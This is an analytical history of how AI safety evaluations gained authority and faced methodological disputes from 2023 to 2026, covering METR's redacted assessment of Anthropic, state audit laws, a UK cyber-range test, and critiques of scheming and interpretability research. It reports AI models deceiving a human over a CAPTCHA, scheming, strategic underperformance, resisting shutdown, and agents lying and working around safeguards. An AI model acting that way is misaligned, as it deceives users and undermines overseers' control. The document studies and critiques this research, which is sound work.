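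Dependence may also affect what evaluators write. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small to oversee Anthropic and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it has worked in a building that also hosts employees of those companies. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess, but that rule does not cover friendships or who owns the office.

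None of this is evidence that METR has softened a conclusion. Its disclosures suggest that it has not, and even Gyges praised its candor. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may put off an awkward question or pick a project that the company is likely to approve, and nobody outside would know. Some employees who deal with evaluators also have reason to be careful, after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. *Credibility, not Capability (2025)*, an academic's blog post, warns that credibility vanishes as soon as people suspect that a researcher's opinions are for sale. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can face the same suspicion if it needs the company's permission to do its work.

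Access also makes research harder to check. METR's time horizon was controversial, but it rested mostly on models that anyone could use. METR also published its data, so Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, could reanalyze it without asking a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, was based on much deeper access to Anthropic. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR in a way that readers of the time horizon paper did not.

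Betley and colleagues needed even less permission to study emergent misalignment. They used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers, and they repeated the experiment on a Chinese model that anyone could download. They could not look inside GPT-4o, so OpenAI's own staff had to work out what had changed there. Outsiders can discover a great deal with ordinary products, but they depend on companies for some explanations, and a company can withdraw a product or restrict its use.

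Developers have their own reasons to share access widely. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download. If several evaluators see the same evidence, a company will find it harder to punish one of them for an unwelcome finding. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Her company may become an evaluator itself, but her point about repeatable tests still holds because a second team can use them to check the first team's results.

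## How results became official authority, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, AI safety researchers could win grants and attract readers, but nobody had to act on their findings. Over the next three years, governments hired people from the field, commissioned a joint report on the science, and wrote safety assessments into law.

### Two government institutes

In 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. David Krueger helped plan the taskforce's research. In November, when Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, later led the institute's research.

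The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST employees opposed his appointment because they thought his ties to effective altruism could compromise the agency's objectivity. The reported objection did not concern his technical record.

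The two institutes resemble boundary organizations, which answer to both scientists and government. Scientists and officials work together in these organizations, usually with professionals who mediate between them, to produce things that each group can use. The political scientist David Guston, who introduced the term in 1999, studied the office that helps scientists at the US National Institutes of Health patent and license their discoveries. Politicians could cite the patents as proof that research spending produced results, and the scientists could earn royalties.

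Shared products of this kind are boundary objects, a concept Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed in 1989 from the history of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors and professional zoologists cared about the museum's specimens and field notes for different reasons, but they could work together because both groups recognized the same objects. An evaluation of an AI model can play a similar role for a researcher who treats it as a measurement, an official who treats it as grounds for a warning, and a company that uses it to support its own risk rating.

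The institutes fit Guston's definition less well on accountability. Each belongs to a government department, which funds it and can change its mission. Outside scientists can ignore an institute's work and its own scientists can quit, but neither group formally controls it. The definition also leaves out AI companies, which decide who may test their unreleased models, so an institute that cannot compel access has to stay on good terms with them too.

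In 2025 both governments used their control to rename and redirect their institutes. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to test for demonstrable risks, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules.

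Ministers drew these boundaries, whereas scientists drew them in Gieryn's three cases. The ministers excluded bias, a central concern of AI ethics, from the official subject. They treated the safety community's long-term worries less harshly, at least in Britain. The British institute's new name alone doesn't reliably show what its staff work on. Five months after it dropped the word "safety", the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control.

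### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report and made Bengio its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute to it, and some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The report summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations.

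The obvious model for the first full AI report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. The experts who wrote the AI report instead had the final say over its content. This protected them from political bargaining but also meant that no government had committed itself to their wording.

Officials can cite the report without deciding for themselves which scientists to believe. That works only if the writers do not overstate how much scientists agree. On loss of control, the 2025 report records that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because of its severity. Latour and Woolgar described scientists dropping the qualifications from a claim as it becomes a fact, but Bengio's writers kept them and gave them official standing. The report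 falls well short of endorsing the fear, but in 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

### Assessments in state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require developers to hire outside assessors, but the framework must cover their use, and developers must disclose how far assessors were involved when they release a new frontier model.

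New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

Illinois went further than California and New York, which let developers do their own assessments. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, but AI has no established profession of auditors with exams and licenses.

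The people with the most experience mostly come from the safety community. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also belongs to NIST's AI safety consortium, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But its ties to AI company staff could disqualify it if Illinois sets strict rules on independence. A large consulting firm would probably have fewer such ties but also less experience with frontier models.

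Meanwhile, companies have been choosing their own assessors. Anthropic and other developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to test frontier models and how such tests can go wrong, and who are financially and operationally independent of the company. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had promised in September.

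Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejected the comparison. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, whereas METR's depends on Anthropic. The Illinois audits may bring AI closer to banking in this respect, since developers will have to have an auditor.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. US nuclear regulators expect a reactor's core to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and they have published detailed guidance on how to calculate this risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thought that talk of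 "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, and that nobody could develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six weeks later, Cotra's own employer, METR, published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it relied heavily on judgment that readers could not inspect. Such a speedup matters because if models help build their successors, a company's technology could improve faster than anyone can check that it is safe.

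METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the team did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

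METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

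When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The published numbers are better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

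### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is both commercial and safety-related, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

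Readers can examine the index and argue about the rate of progress, but they cannot check the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that claim. Cotra had not worked on the project or seen the full version. Anyone who accepts the claim has to trust METR's competence and honesty. That trust may not be enough, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

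Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with calculations. Cotra assumed that research progress depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments, each raised to the power of one half. On that assumption, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labor by between four and nine to make this kind of progress two to three times as fast. She raised her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. This roughly matched the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported. Their reports are weak support, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed.

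Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a similar model to challenge the 80 percent figure:

rate of software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labor doubles and R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes about 46 percent faster. If both double, it becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. Once he allowed for this, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. METR may have taken this into account, but readers who cannot see its reasons cannot check and can only compare assumptions about exponents.

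METR's record gives readers some grounds for trust. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the report cited a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly designed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

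That review also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it wrote that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

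Readers also have some reasons for doubt. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

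It is unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid acceleration made its technology look more dangerous, but it might also have appealed to investors as the company prepared to go public. OpenAI had faced a similar suspicion over GPT-2. METR's own expectations are more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the team was not simply confirming what it already believed.

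A smaller review had gone more smoothly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. The team that spent eleven weeks at the company learned far more but could publish a smaller share of what mattered. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the more an evaluator learns about how a company trains its models, the more the company will want to keep private.

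Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A second group of evaluators with the same access could also check METR's reading of the evidence. The public would still have to trust somebody, but would no longer rely on a single organization.

### A test with a public method

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report that required less trust from readers. It describes a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model practices hacking. The institute's staff had reviewed the network's security and had not planted any route into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times before an infrastructure problem stopped its last attempt, and the older GPT-5.6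 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The older model's failures make the result more convincing because they show that the network was not simply easy to enter. The institute also disclosed conditions that favored the newer models. It had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

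Anyone can download the full paper and judge whether the method supports the conclusion. A security researcher could also build a similar network and test other models on it. But an outsider could not repeat the original experiment without OpenAI's cooperation, because the public versions of its models have safeguards on. The institute needed special access, as METR did, though recognizing a successful break-in is much easier than identifying what caused a change in research speed.

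The result quickly moved from research into official advice. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's national cybersecurity agency responded by saying organizations must reassess their resilience now. In Guston's terms, the report was a good boundary object because researchers could study the attack, and officials could act on it without settling any argument about extinction.

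### Staying or leaving

While governments and companies were deciding which outsiders to trust, some insiders concluded that they could no longer speak honestly or usefully while in their jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

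Robinson's departure raises a concern about laws that rely on developers' own documents. California regulators receive reports written by a company's staff, and Robinson, who had overseen such writing, said that something was wrong at the company that produced them. His criticism does not show that any particular report was false, but it gives regulators a reason to ask who checks a report before they receive it.

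On October 8 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. As chair of the International AI Safety Report he helps record what experts agree on, but this was personal advice on a question that divides them. The advice has some force because a company can fire a critic, decide which papers come out, and point to its safety staff when the public asks whether it is being careful. Someone who has left can speak without the company's approval, though confidentiality agreements may still apply.

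Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company and still spoke publicly about the risk. That September he gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. He can see evidence about Anthropic's current models that Bengio cannot, and such a high estimate is hardly good publicity for the company, though a listener might suspect him of going easy on his employer's models.

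There are also practical reasons to stay. METR could not have done its assessment without Anthropic employees who understood the data and agreed to interviews. If everyone who worries most about safety leaves, evaluators will have to depend on people who worry less. Insiders may also be able to change decisions. Cotra mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Staff probably argued for this, though public criticism could have had the same effect.

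The disadvantage of leaving an AI company grows with time. Coxon and Robinson can speak with authority about the companies they knew in 2026, but the models are changing quickly and former employees no longer see the new ones. Sparrow, the hormone researcher, found that much of his credibility had belonged to his laboratory. People who leave an AI company may keep their reputation for honesty but have little new evidence to offer within a year or two.

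## Disputes over what counts as sound method, 2024 to 2026

Once governments and companies began to act on AI safety research, more people had reason to care how good its methods were. Some of the sharpest complaints came from inside the field or from its nearest neighbors. A critic who points out that an experiment had no control group may want a better experiment, or may want readers to stop treating the experimenters as scientists. Gieryn explained what scientists gain by drawing such boundaries, but he gave no rule for telling an exclusion from a sound objection. Three questions make a rough working test, though sociologists do not use it and nobody has tried it on other cases:

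1. Does the objection name a fault that the researchers could repair?
2. Do people excuse the same fault in accepted machine learning papers?
3. Does the objection judge the study, or the kind of person who wrote it?

Ordinary criticism identifies something to fix, applies the same standard to everyone, and focuses on the study. Boundary-work tends to identify nothing fixable, apply standards selectively, and focus on the researchers. A single text often does both. An objection that looks like boundary-work can still be right, because a flaw is real even if critics overlook it in other people's work, and an author's motives can be a good reason to recheck the data.

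### Machine learning as alchemy

The standard of accepted machine learning papers is itself in dispute. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize at the NeurIPS conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He said that alchemists had made advances in metallurgy and glassmaking but had false theories about why their methods worked. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

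One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks faster. Researchers said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which roughly means that the numbers reaching each layer keep changing while the earlier layers learn. Rahimi complained that nobody had backed this up with a theorem or an experiment. The next year, researchers at MIT tested the explanation and found little support for it, although the technique worked.

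Yann LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He said engineers often build things before anyone understands them, as they built steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics. He added that this kind of demand for theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade.

Calling a field "alchemy" is boundary-work, but Rahimi said it of his own profession and named a fault that others could test. His criticism did not lower machine learning's standing as a science. Weak methods are also widespread in the field. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from six major conferences and journals in machine learning and language processing. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27 percent relied at least partly on convenience samples. Anyone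 who faults safety researchers for loose statistics is therefore holding them to a higher standard than the rest of the profession usually meets, which may be reasonable if governments are going to act on the results.

### Scheming and the ape-language studies

An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers looking for scheming were repeating the mistakes of psychologists who had tried to teach language to apes.

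In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space program. They raised her in a trailer with clothes and toys, and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which suggested that she could combine words to say something new. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla called Koko had learned more than a thousand signs, and in 1978 she announced that language was no longer "the exclusive domain of man".

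Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. Nim, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, learned 128 signs. But Terrace's videotapes of their sessions showed teachers making the appropriate sign a fraction of a second before Nim did, as Terrace recalled in Columbia University's *Project Nim Revisited*. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumbled, repetitive request for an orange, much like what a chimpanzee would have produced by signing almost at random until someone handed over the fruit. Terrace published his analysis in 1979, and funders stopped supporting research on the subject.

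Psychologists had known about this kind of mistake since the early 1900s, when a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was watching his questioners, who leaned forward while he tapped and jerked their heads back slightly when he reached the right number.

#### Four complaints about method

Summerfield and colleagues first objected that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal. In one famous story, a model tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the browsing for the model. Researchers frequently warn that such results are preliminary, but others who cite the results tend to omit the warnings. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the primary studies they had presented as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed.

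Critics found that many studies lacked a proper comparison. Without one, a report that models sometimes behave imperfectly means little, because their output is partly random and they make mistakes. One study of cheating at a board game counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although an unexpected move may simply be a bad one. In another experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did, so the result cannot distinguish strategic underperformance from obedience.

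Their third complaint was that researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In a typical experiment, a model plays an assistant at an invented company, is told to achieve a goal no matter what, and discovers an unethical way to do it. If the model takes that route, it may be scheming or following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suspected that much of the apparent menace comes from the story. They imagined telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, but the experiment would have the same structure as some studies of models that resist being switched off.

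Finally, Summerfield and colleagues objected to language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. One paper used "pretending" or related words 137 times. The critics compared a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance is weak evidence of what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage.

Researchers can address all four complaints by counting how often a behavior occurs, adding a control condition, registering their analysis in advance and saying what would prove them wrong. Summerfield and colleagues pointed to safety researchers who already did some of this. For example, they praised the study of emergent misalignment by Betley's team for testing carefully when the behavior spreads.

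#### The charge of groupthink

In the same paper, Summerfield and colleagues also wrote that people who worry about AI may read too much into signs of "rogue" behavior. They added that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close-knit community that expects extremely capable AI soon, and that this creates a constant risk of groupthink.

An experimenter cannot simply stop being worried, so this part of the charge looks more like boundary-work. It does have some basis in the history of ape-language research, where the Gardners raised Washoe as their child and Patterson called herself Koko's mother. Some remedies for bias, such as designing an experiment with someone who expects the opposite result, also work whatever the bias's source. But the charge applies to nearly everyone who studies AI, which weakens it. Employees of a company that sells a model, for example,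 have a reason to read too little into the same behavior.

The authors probably did not aim to exclude other researchers from the field. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and they thanked Geoffrey Irving for comments. They wrote that they wanted stricter methods because they took the risks seriously, and warned that work without credibility harms the whole field. They did have an interest in the outcome, though this does not make them wrong about control groups. A government institute needs officials to believe its findings and may suffer when other researchers exaggerate.

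#### What happened after Terrace

Summerfield and colleagues credited Terrace's analysis with ending the ape-language project, but the dispute then became uglier. In May 1980 Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and communication, held a conference at the New York Academy of Sciences on the Clever Hans effect. By then, ape-language researchers had received millions of dollars in grants and published in peer-reviewed journals. According to *What's in a Label?*, an abstract for a history of science meeting in July 2026, Sebeok insisted that their experiments were not science at all, rather than bad science, which let him avoid the questions they had raised.

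Fowler (1980), in *The Clever Hans Phenomenon Conference*, described the meeting as an attempt to discredit the whole subject. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh had filmed two chimpanzees using symbols to exchange food with no human present, which answered the objection that trainers were prompting the animals. She said Sebeok refused to watch the unedited tape because of the camera angle, though he did not know where the camera had been. He later said he no longer visited laboratories because they "stage situations". The magician James Randi told the audience he thought the researchers were committing fraud, then admitted he had not read the studies or seen the films. Fowler sided with the ape researchers, so her account may flatter them.

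In a letter that December, Umiker-Sebeok and Sebeok (1980) wrote that one researcher's fellow psychologists would have to judge how far she was "a victim of self-deception". They questioned the researcher herself, whereas Terrace had counted signs on a videotape. But Terrace's standard was not entirely fair. He had counted interrupting and imitating their teachers against the apes, and a reply in The New York Review of Books pointed out that children do both while learning to speak. This weakens that part of his case but does not explain away the prompting. Researchers were still arguing about the apes decades later, according to *Words matter*, a response to Terrace's 2019 book about Nim.

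The ape studies are a warning about careless experimenters, but also about critics who stop looking at new evidence, as Sebeok did after Savage-Rumbaugh tried to fix the fault in the experiments.

#### Replies from safety researchers

Researchers who study scheming got a better hearing, and they also listened to their critics. One who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of what it said about controls and theory, but argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. An experimenter needs a control condition to estimate how often a model will misbehave, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. This is correct, but readers easily mistake a counterexample for an estimate, as they did with the story of the deceived worker.

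The same researcher rejected the complaint about mental language, arguing that if a model plays a character, users deal with that character, and its apparent goals matter to them regardless of what produces them. Another commenter added that nobody can define strategic deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. On this point the two sides disagree about what makes a good description, and experiments with control groups won't resolve that.

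Some people argue that the possible consequences are so bad that any sign of scheming should count as evidence, a reply Summerfield and colleagues had also anticipated. They answered that the importance of an outcome should not change how researchers interpret the data, because that invites bias. They conceded that their analogy fails in one respect, because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, become more capable every few months, so careful work can arrive too late to matter. But they thought researchers had favored speed too much.

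Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) later turned this kind of complaint into a scoring procedure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

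The evidence for strategic deception, which is close to scheming, was rated "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. No study rated high on whether its results would hold in the real world. The strongest study was evidence against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, were at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. They had a strong incentive to rate the evidence highly, so their cautious rating is more persuasive than the same rating from a skeptic would be.

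Uuk and colleagues also thought that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, so weak evidence could reflect ethical restraint rather than an absence of danger. Their sample covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and AI agents have since lied and worked around safeguards in ordinary use. Those incidents partly address the complaint about contrived scenarios, although they also lack control groups.

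### Mechanistic interpretability

The dispute over interpretability began with the term "mechanistic interpretability." Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 for research that tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the term came to describe a group of people.

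In the strict sense, a mechanistic explanation identifies the internal causes of a model's behavior. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" may predict "B". Researchers explained this with two components, one that finds an earlier "A" and another that identifies what came next. A correlation between part of the model and the letter "B" would not be enough to establish a cause, so researchers can interfere with these components to see whether the prediction changes.

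Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. Saliency maps dominated interpretability research on images at the time, but many researchers had begun to doubt them. His approach was new in that field. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, moved on to language models, where other researchers had been publishing similar analyses since about 2016. Those researchers had held their own workshop since 2018, and the main conference on language processing had added a track on the subject in 2020.

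Most of the newcomers did not join them. Many came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that AI might threaten human survival. Until the middle of 2023, they shared most of their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems. The older group did not read the forums, and the newcomers assumed it was not interested.

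#### The complaint of rediscovery

When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, language-processing researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of work on its subject, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing.

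Probing shows why the complaint matters for more than credit. A researcher trains a small program, the probe, to read some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe does not prove that the model has learned about nouns. Early experimenters found that probes sometimes seemed to get more information out of random numbers than out of a trained model, so much of the probes' success must have come from the probes themselves. Language-processing researchers responded with control tasks and simpler probes. Mechanistic researchers who skip that literature risk repeating the earlier mistake of crediting the model with what the probe learned.

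By the working test, this criticism is mostly good. Reading the earlier papers and using their baselines would fix the problem. The older group had no grounds for feeling superior, since it had made the same mistakes in accepted papers before correcting them. It had also been excluded itself, because many people in machine learning regarded language as a mere application. At the 2020 ICML conference, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any conference on language.

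The boundary between the two groups has little to do with method. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, did not strictly define the field in his popular 2022 guide, but wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted one technique as mechanistic but excluded the paper he attributed it to. Andreas wondered whether the difference was mainly in the authors' social networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers in much the same way, by how the lead authors had entered the field, to describe a division they wanted to close.

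#### Hendrycks, DeepMind and the defense

Dan Hendrycks rejected the research direction itself. Transformer quoted him as saying that the enthusiasm came from Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But that only explains why the work is popular, and it would apply equally well if the work were succeeding.

Language-processing researchers had already made a technical version of the objection, arguing that nobody can understand a large model by adding up its parts, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and those concepts can combine in complicated ways. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have tried to fix this specific problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many simpler features. Researchers still have to show that those features cause the model's behavior, which takes a lot of resources.

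Google DeepMind cut back some of its mechanistic work in late 2025. Boundary-work is an unlikely explanation, because the company had little reason to discredit its own staff. The decision suggests that some projects had produced less than DeepMind hoped, or that other projects looked better. It is weaker evidence about mechanistic work as a whole, because one company cut back only part of its program.

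Saphra and Wiegreffe gave the newcomers a qualified defense. The discovery of paired components, like those that complete "ABABA", excited language-processing researchers because earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time. Mechanistic researchers had also tested their claims about these components by intervention more often than the older group had. And they had made interpretability popular, which helped everyone who worked on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the alignment community might lose interest and withdraw some of its funding, but expected others to continue out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use.

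OpenAI's later work on emergent misalignment supports the defense. Its researchers traced much of the bad behavior to a pattern inside the models, and a method that can do this is useful even if it never explains a whole model.

### Safetywashing

Hendrycks also supplied the idea for a much broader critique. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. If a larger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" test, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

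To score each model's general capability, they collected results for 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

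#### Reading one correlation

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

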